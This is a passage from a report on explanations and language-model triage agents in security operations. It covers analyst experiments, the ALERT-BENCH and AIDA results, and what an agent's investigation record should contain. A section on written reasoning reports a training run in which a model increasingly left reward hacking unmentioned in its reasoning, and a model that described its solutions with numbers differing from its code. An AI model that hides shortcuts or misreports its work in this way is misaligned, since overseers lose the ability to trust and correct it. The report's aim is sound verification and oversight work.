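| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 67.3 | 9.7% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 65.6 | 10.0% | 40.5% |
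| Score and LIME explanation | 57.7 | 11.6% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 56.3 | 9.0% | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 62.2 | 9.7% | 29.9% |

The score made analysts much faster. Adding the real explanations slowed them down again and did not significantly improve regret or accuracy. Analysts rated the placebo explanations poorly, but their decisions were about as good with those as with the real ones.

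Explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. But regret was highest with LIME, so anyone relying on a satisfaction survey would have wrongly concluded that the explanations worked.

The explanations may have made analysts worse at catching fraud. Analysts caught about 49% of fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% with a genuine explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, but each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments, so a real drop of ten percentage points is still possible.

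An earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues, with the same three analysts and explanation methods, found that explanations restored much of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the model's score. But half of its transactions were fraudulent, it treated every mistake as equally costly, and analysts couldn't escalate. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the true fraud rate of 15%, and the benefit disappeared. Security experiments with unrealistically many attacks could be distorted in the same way.

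The fraud experiment has its own weaknesses. It tested only three analysts, too few to represent the profession. They went through the conditions in sequence, so practice could have affected the comparison. The slowest explanation condition came first and the placebos came last, when the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. They also got no feedback on their mistakes.

In interviews afterwards, one analyst reported ignoring explanations that didn't make sense, and another reported double-checking them. They wanted explanations they could easily check against the transaction data and a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been.

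### Explanations help when people can check them

In experiments outside security, explanations have reduced over-reliance on AI in some cases and increased it in others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit code, gives a plausible reason based on earlier research with people. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can increase it otherwise.

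In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. These questions are a good example of checkable problems because everything needed to judge an argument is on the page. When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and rejected 27.5% of its wrong ones. When they also saw a written explanation from a language model, they agreed with 89.2% of the correct answers and rejected 47.5% of the wrong ones, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

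Analysts often can't check an explanation so easily. "The sender is a known supplier" may sound persuasive, but an analyst has to search purchasing records to confirm it. The LSAT result therefore gives more reason to expect explanations to help when they link to the evidence than when they only sound reasonable.

Explanations can also help and mislead at the same time. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's advice and showed only some of them which features the advice was based on. They counted how often people switched from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one. Greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer such switches. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the result, both of which were associated with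 more switches. Analysts who must sign off on each closed alert may see the AI's responsibility differently.

An AI's errors may be especially hard for people to catch when it wrongly dismisses something. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which people screened new ideas with an AI's recommendations. Adding written explanations made them more likely to follow the AI, particularly when it recommended rejecting an idea, and some of those rejections were wrong. Unlike the phishing trial, this experiment included a group that received recommendations without explanations. Its result makes it more plausible that the rationales contributed to the missed phishing emails, although judging ideas is a very different task from detecting phishing.

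Labeling a decision as AI-made can also affect how people treat a mistake in it. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part in an experiment and were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it. However, *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that in a security task, whether people saw a recommendation as biased depended on whether they disagreed with it, regardless of whether it came from a person or an AI.

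### Incident summaries and whole platforms

AI can also write the incident summary that managers, auditors and lawyers read later. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 18 Google analysts and 50 past incidents. Analysts preferred the original human summary to one written entirely by AI in 61% of comparisons. They found factual errors in 42% of the AI summaries and missing details in 35%.

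Two analysts preferred summaries that other analysts had edited from an AI draft to the original summaries in 77% of comparisons. But busy analysts had written the originals while working on live incidents, whereas the study's participants had been asked to write a good summary. The summaries that participants wrote from scratch in the same sessions would have made a fairer comparison. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not significant.

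The study used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, so current models may make fewer errors. Even with better models, it will matter how many errors remain after a person edits the draft. Kramer and colleagues asked editors how much they had corrected but didn't count the errors the editors missed. They warn that tired analysts may miss some, and suggest regularly reviewing a sample of summaries.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared simulated investigations with and without Dropzone AI's commercial platform. Analysts who used the platform were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate. The platform gathers evidence and investigates alerts, and the study tested it only as a whole, so the results don't show how much explanations contributed to the gains, if at all. Participants also came to view AI more positively in 94% of cases, but this is weak evidence about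 their decisions, as the confident fraud analysts showed.

### A human study that exists only as a plan

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) describes an experiment with 40 participants, 25 from a university and 15 practitioners, but leaves it to future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval. Some sentences read as if the researchers had already recruited the participants, but all the paper's results come from simulations.

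The simulated analysts follow fixed rules. With a misleading confidence display, they escalate an alert only if its score is at least 0.70. With the proposed display, they use calibrated scores and a threshold based on costs:

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold t is 1/11, or about 0.09. For one detector, the proposed rule cut missed attacks from 32,490 to 2,286 and raised false alarms from 9,285 to 20,396. The formula is useful for setting a threshold, but the rule was bound to catch more attacks because it escalated far more alerts. The simulation also can't show whether real analysts would follow either rule.

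### Isolating the explanation

An experiment that isolates the explanation would need at least four groups of analysts, assigned at random:

| Group | Sees the agent's verdict | Sees an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | No |
| Verdict only | Yes | No |
| Verdict and explanation | Yes | The one the agent wrote for this alert |
| Verdict and placebo | Yes | One the agent wrote for a similar alert with the same verdict |

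Every group would see the same alerts in the same order, which would remove the ambiguity in the phishing trial. Comparing the second and third groups would measure the effect of adding an explanation. The placebo group would show whether the explanation's content matters or whether any fluent paragraph would have the same effect. Researchers could also vary how persuasive the explanations are, as Bakdash and Kantarcioglu (2026) did in a large experiment on classification tasks.

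The wrong verdicts should be mistakes the agent actually made, shown with the rationales it wrote at the time. Researchers can collect them from closed cases with known outcomes, so no live attack goes unanswered. The explanation should appear on the main screen, and software should record whether analysts read it and which evidence they opened next.

Experiments should report results for correct and incorrect verdicts separately. An explanation could raise overall accuracy by helping analysts accept correct verdicts, but still be dangerous if it also leads them to miss more attacks that the AI wrongly cleared. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of practitioners' views, recommends comparing junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with different reasoning, source citations and confidence indicators.

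Participants in these experiments should not judge the same alert twice, because a better second answer could come from seeing the alert again rather than from the explanation. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) compared SHAP explanations with a confidence score alone, but in one part of its experiment participants saw each case first without the explanation and then with it.

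The experiment would also have to be larger than the phishing trial. Suppose analysts miss 46% of wrongly cleared attacks with an explanation and 31% with only the verdict. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 160 analysts per group if each sees one such attack. If each sees four, the number needed may fall to about 65 rather than 40, because one analyst's decisions tend to resemble each other.

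Realistic attack rates make these experiments harder to run. If 1% of alerts are real attacks and the agent catches 80% of those, an analyst has to triage about 2,000 alerts to see four that the agent wrongly cleared. At two minutes per alert, that is about 67 hours of work per analyst, so a SOC would have to mix the recorded cases into ordinary shifts over several weeks.

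## Investigation records of language-model triage agents

The agent in Microsoft's phishing trial gave analysts a verdict and a short rationale. An agent that searches a company's logs before deciding can leave a fuller record, including every search it ran and the results. An analyst can rerun those searches, but what the agent writes about them is much harder to verify.

### How a triage agent works

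A triage agent is a language model that a control program connects to search tools. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, describe such agents as running a loop of planning, acting and reflecting, with a memory that carries over between steps. For one alert, the loop runs roughly like this:

1. The program gives the model the alert, its instructions and a description of the tools.
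2. The model writes a request, such as a search for one user's logins in a ten-minute window.
3. The program runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next.
4. The model writes another request or gives a verdict with a rationale.

A learned detector computes the same features for every event, but an agent chooses its own evidence. Suppose an agent gets the alert about the accounts workstation that contacted an unfamiliar server at 3:14 a.m. It searches for newly installed software and finds nothing. Then it searches for other machines that contacted the same server, finds 41, and closes the alert. It leaves three things behind:

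- **Search log:** the two queries and their results.
- **Written reasoning**, also called chain of thought: the text the model produced while working toward a verdict, such as "41 machines started the same evening, which suggests a rollout."
- **Final rationale:** the justification attached to the verdict, such as "Traffic matches a newly deployed backup program."

An analyst can directly check only the search log against the systems the agent searched, for example by repeating the second query to see whether it returns 41 machines. Comparing the rationale with the log also shows that no search result mentioned a backup program. Neither check shows whether the written reasoning led to the verdict, because the model's computation takes place in its internal numbers and the text is one of the outputs. The log records which results the model received, but not which ones affected the verdict.

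### A test in which agents have to find the evidence

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) noted a lack of systematic studies of language models in security incident analysis. Its benchmark supplies each alert with a relevant network recording, so the agent doesn't have to decide where to look. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built ALERT-BENCH to also test how agents decide where to look.

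The agents were tested on a sample of 1,247 alerts, generated by replaying four days of recorded telemetry from a public dataset through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. An agent starts with one alert and can retrieve related alerts, search for an address or user name, count alerts over time, look for unusual patterns and look up a machine. The dataset's attack labels stay hidden until scoring.

Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack. The attacker's search for hidden web directories produced 126 of them, and a scan for weaknesses in the website software WordPress produced 94. Three came from scanning for network services and two from gaining administrator rights.

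Tsegai and colleagues ran five common agent designs on every alert, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The table's miss rates for ReAct and Self-Refine are derived from other counts in the paper.

| Design | How it investigates | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own verdict | 51.1% |
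| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after seeing the last result | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 70.2% |

More computation didn't help. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed the most attacks.

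These rates are per alert, not per attack. A directory scan can raise dozens of alerts, and the SOC learns of the scan if the agent escalates any one of them. The rates are more worrying for attack steps that raise only one or two alerts, such as gaining administrator rights.

Most of the evidence was available to the agents, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of the five designs. But a SOC that accepted an escalation from any of the five would also have sent its analysts 143 harmless alerts.

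### Empty searches, self-review and early closures

The search logs show that ReAct and Direct-Prompt dismissed attack alerts more often when their searches returned no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 missed attack alerts came from investigations that had retrieved no records.

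An empty search result is weak evidence of safety, because the agent may have picked the wrong time window, misspelled a user name or queried a log that never arrived. In this sample, 82% of the 1,148 alerts that agents dismissed without retrieving any records were harmless, the same share as among all alerts, so dismissing alerts at random would have been right just as often.

The empty results weren't randomly assigned, so some of these alerts may have been harder. But ReAct and Direct-Prompt made similar decisions when they had records to examine. ReAct more often found no records, which partly explains why its extra searching didn't help.

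Self-review made the verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions on review, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases, the agent had retrieved no new records, so most of the changes came from reinterpreting records it had already read. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong.

Self-Refine review mainly increased false alarms, from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification review reversed correct escalations, which reduced the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67. Missing those attacks would be much worse for a SOC than handling the extra false alarms.

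Agents also searched no more before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though a closed alert may never be reviewed again. The ratio of searches before the two decisions ranged from 0.86 to 1.25. In four of the five designs, fewer searches returned results before a closure than before an escalation. ReAct averaged 0.92 such searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation.

### AIDA's ledger, challenger and judge

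Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA around these failures. Its parts share an append-only ledger, a record to which they can add entries but in which they can't change or delete any. AIDA works in rounds:

1. A language-model agent called the Strategist decides what to search for. An ordinary program, the Executor, runs each search and writes the outcome into the ledger, with separate entry types for records found, no records found and a failed search.
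2. After at most five searches, the Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the ledger entries behind it.
3. A second agent, the Adversary, challenges that verdict. It sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, so it can't simply inherit the same train of thought.
4. A third agent, the Judge, weighs both sides and either decides or names the evidence that another round should collect. There can be three rounds.

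The Judge may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of an attack. To close one, it needs either a positive sign that the activity was harmless or a search thorough enough to justify stopping.

In one case, an employee's mail account recorded seven logins in three minutes. The Strategist classified this as an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95. The Adversary countered with evidence that every login had succeeded and come from one internal address, as happens when a mail program reconnects. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

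On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, which is close to the lowest possible rate because 18.0% were attacks. Its F1 score was 0.958, compared with 0.744 for Direct-Prompt. It took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, so the example detector's 1,010 daily alerts would cost roughly $110 a day.

The Challenger and the Judge probably contribute less than this comparison suggests. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, and each time it correctly canceled a false alarm. It never flagged an attack that the Strategist had dismissed, and it never triggered another round.

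A smaller test on 300 alerts supports the same conclusion. The Strategist alone and the full system each caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts. The full system raised one false alarm, compared with five for the Strategist alone, and processed more than five times as much text. Its F1 score was higher (0.952 against 0.917), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Most of the gain in attacks caught therefore came before any challenge to the verdict, and the Strategist's instructions are a likely cause. They describe wrongly dismissing an alert as the more serious mistake, advise trying other searches when one comes back empty, and warn that for scans the alert's own content may be the only sign of an attack. Scans account for nearly all the attack alerts in this test. The team had adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. The paper doesn't include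 the instructions for the five common designs, so readers can't tell whether those designs received similar advice.

### Two rules that beat the agents

The breakdown of alerts by detection rule raises a larger problem. Two Wazuh rules, which fire when a web server answers requests with a "400" error, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A SOC that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would get

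F1 = (2 × 220) / (2 × 220 + 0 + 5) ≈ 0.989

where 0 is the number of false alarms and 5 the number of missed attack alerts. That is better than AIDA's 0.958. The rules would miss 2.2% of the attack alerts and escalate 17.6% of all alerts, without running a single search.

AIDA's high score is therefore poor evidence that it investigates well. An agent that treated web errors as attacks and everything else as harmless would score even higher, and could still write a plausible rationale for each alert. AIDA's results come close to that pattern, since it caught 217 of the 220 directory and WordPress scanning alerts but only one of the other five. Audits found the same weakness in training data for learned detectors, where one accidental feature could separate the classes.

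The two rules could not replace an agent, though, because they look perfect only when the labels are already known. On another network, broken links and search-engine crawlers would trigger them constantly.

The finding that the five common designs failed also holds, because they received the same easily separated alerts and still missed at least 40%. The split between rules has less effect on the finding about empty searches, which compares attack alerts with one another.

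The comparison of effort is less reliable. The harmless alerts were mostly mail logins and routine network alerts, while the attack alerts were mostly web errors, and these may need different amounts of searching. The mix of alerts could also explain part of why AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

A second scenario gives somewhat better evidence. It included password cracking and data theft, and Tsegai and colleagues left AIDA's instructions unchanged. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts among 337 alerts, with two false alarms. With only 20 attack alerts, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. For this scenario, the team didn't report the other designs' results or break down the attack alerts by rule. AIDA missed one attack alert because of a narrow search. The agent searched for a web address that appeared only once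 in a large scan and found only the original alert, and all three language-model agents agreed to close the alert.

Results also depend heavily on the model. With AIDA's design, one small open model (Qwen3.5 9B) matched GPT-4.1's score of 0.952 on the 300 alerts, while another (Llama 3.1 8B) scored 0.098. GPT-4.1 is more than a year old, and newer models may do much better even in simple designs. Any test of these agents should report the two-rule score next to theirs, because it takes minutes to calculate and shows how much of the task needs no investigation.

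### Written reasoning as an explanation

Written reasoning has one advantage over methods like LIME and SHAP. It can influence the verdict, because the model produces it first and then uses it as input. An analyst who reads "no failed logins, so probably a mail program" may be seeing a step the model used, but the text may also omit whatever mattered most to the verdict.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading a model's reasoning is a promising way to detect an intention to misbehave. It recommends using this method alongside other safety methods because some misbehavior still goes unnoticed. It also warns that the method may not keep working, since it depends on how developers build their models.

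Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete record of what it did. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which training put pressure on the reasoning text itself. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

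Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without visibility into the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the drop.

The run didn't involve security alerts, so its percentages can't be applied to a triage agent. But a vendor could unintentionally create similar pressure. If reviewers mark down reasoning that includes "I haven't checked the server logs", the agent may learn to check the logs, or it may just learn to leave that sentence out.

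UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found in pre-deployment tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique that works partly outside the usual sequence of written steps, so some reasoning may never become text.

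The final rationale needs checking too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its own code. The differences changed what the solutions did, and they were found only because someone compared the description with the code.

An engineer with a complete search log can test an agent's stated reason instead of trusting it. For example, if an agent closed an alert and cited an approved change ticket, the engineer can rerun the agent on the stored results 20 times with the ticket and 20 times without. If the agent closes the alert about as often either way, the ticket probably wasn't needed for the verdict. At AIDA's cost, the 40 runs would total about $4.40.

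This is the removal test from the laboratory studies, applied to search results instead of features. Like the original test, it can miss a reason for a verdict when another reason would have been enough on its own. The repeated runs are necessary because a language model can give different verdicts on the same input.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can show a reviewer that the agent considered stolen credentials but never searched for them. A SOC can use it to decide what to check, but shouldn't present it to an auditor as the reason for the agent's decision.

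### When the agent acts on its own verdict

A wrong verdict does more damage when nobody reviews it before the system acts on it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the response to 73 attacks under different policies. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under another, the system isolated a machine or account once the model was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts the model labeled benign, and left the rest to a person.

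| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was faster and needed far less work, but it contained about half as many attacks. Two of its 16 daily actions affected harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an incident. The speed advantage is a rough estimate because the simulation used assumed times for human alert review and the two medians cover different sets of attacks.

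If a triage agent can isolate systems, its investigation record must cover each action as well as each verdict. For each action, the record must show what the agent isolated, which search log entries supported the action, and how a person can reverse it.

### What an agent's record has to contain

An agent's record needs the general fields of a decision record, such as the model version and the later outcome, plus a history of the investigation. The next table shows a possible history of a more careful investigation of the accounts workstation.

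| Step | Search | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software installed on the workstation, past 24 hours | Failed: the server timed out | Nothing |
| 2 | The same search again | No records; the machine last sent installation logs nine days ago | Nothing, because the log is missing |
| 3 | Machines that contacted the same server, past seven days | 41 machines, all since the previous evening | Something spread widely that evening |
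| 4 | Change tickets that name the server | One approved ticket for a new backup program | A legitimate explanation |

If the record kept only successful searches with results, it would omit steps 1 and 2, and a reviewer would never learn that nobody had been able to check for new software. If it listed step 2 as "no records", the missing log would look like evidence of a clean machine. ALERT-BENCH's logs separate failed searches from empty ones, but a SOC also needs the note about when the log last arrived, because a search of a log that has stopped arriving still succeeds and returns nothing.

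Each entry should record the exact query, with its time window and filters, the time it ran, and the outcome. One possible outcome is that the software cut the results short because there were too many. A retry should get its own entry, as in step 2.

The record also needs a copy of the results, because the same query may return something else a month later. The copy should include the version given to the model. AIDA's Executor trims each result to selected fields, and the Strategist receives older results only as summaries. A vital detail can therefore be in the SIEM, and even in the raw search result, but missing from the model's input when it makes a decision.

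The record should include the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and search limit because changing any of them can change the verdict. It should also include the reason the agent stopped, to distinguish an agent that ended its investigation on its own after two searches from one that reached its limit while still investigating.

The record should keep every provisional verdict along with the final one, so a reviewer can see whether new evidence arrived before the agent changed its verdict. Reversals in Self-Refine usually happened without new evidence. The rationale should link each factual claim to a numbered search result. Software can check that the result exists, but a person has to judge whether it supports the claim. The written reasoning can go in a separate field, labeled as model-generated text.

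None of this takes much storage. AIDA processes about 34,000 tokens per alert, or roughly 140 kilobytes of text. Keeping all of it for 1,010 alerts a day would take about 25 gigabytes over six months.

An append-only ledger stops an agent from rewriting its history, but it can't guarantee that the history is complete or that the agent asked sensible questions. Tsegai and colleagues also left open whether analysts with such a ledger would review alerts faster or overrule the agent more wisely.

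A SOC can use the outcome field immediately by having a person review every alert that an agent closed without retrieving a record. On ALERT-BENCH, that rule would have caught 211 of the five designs' 602 misses and required 937 reviews of harmless alerts. Where attacks are rarer, each catch would require many more reviews. Software could first retry the search with a wider time window and send the alert to a person only if that also returned nothing.
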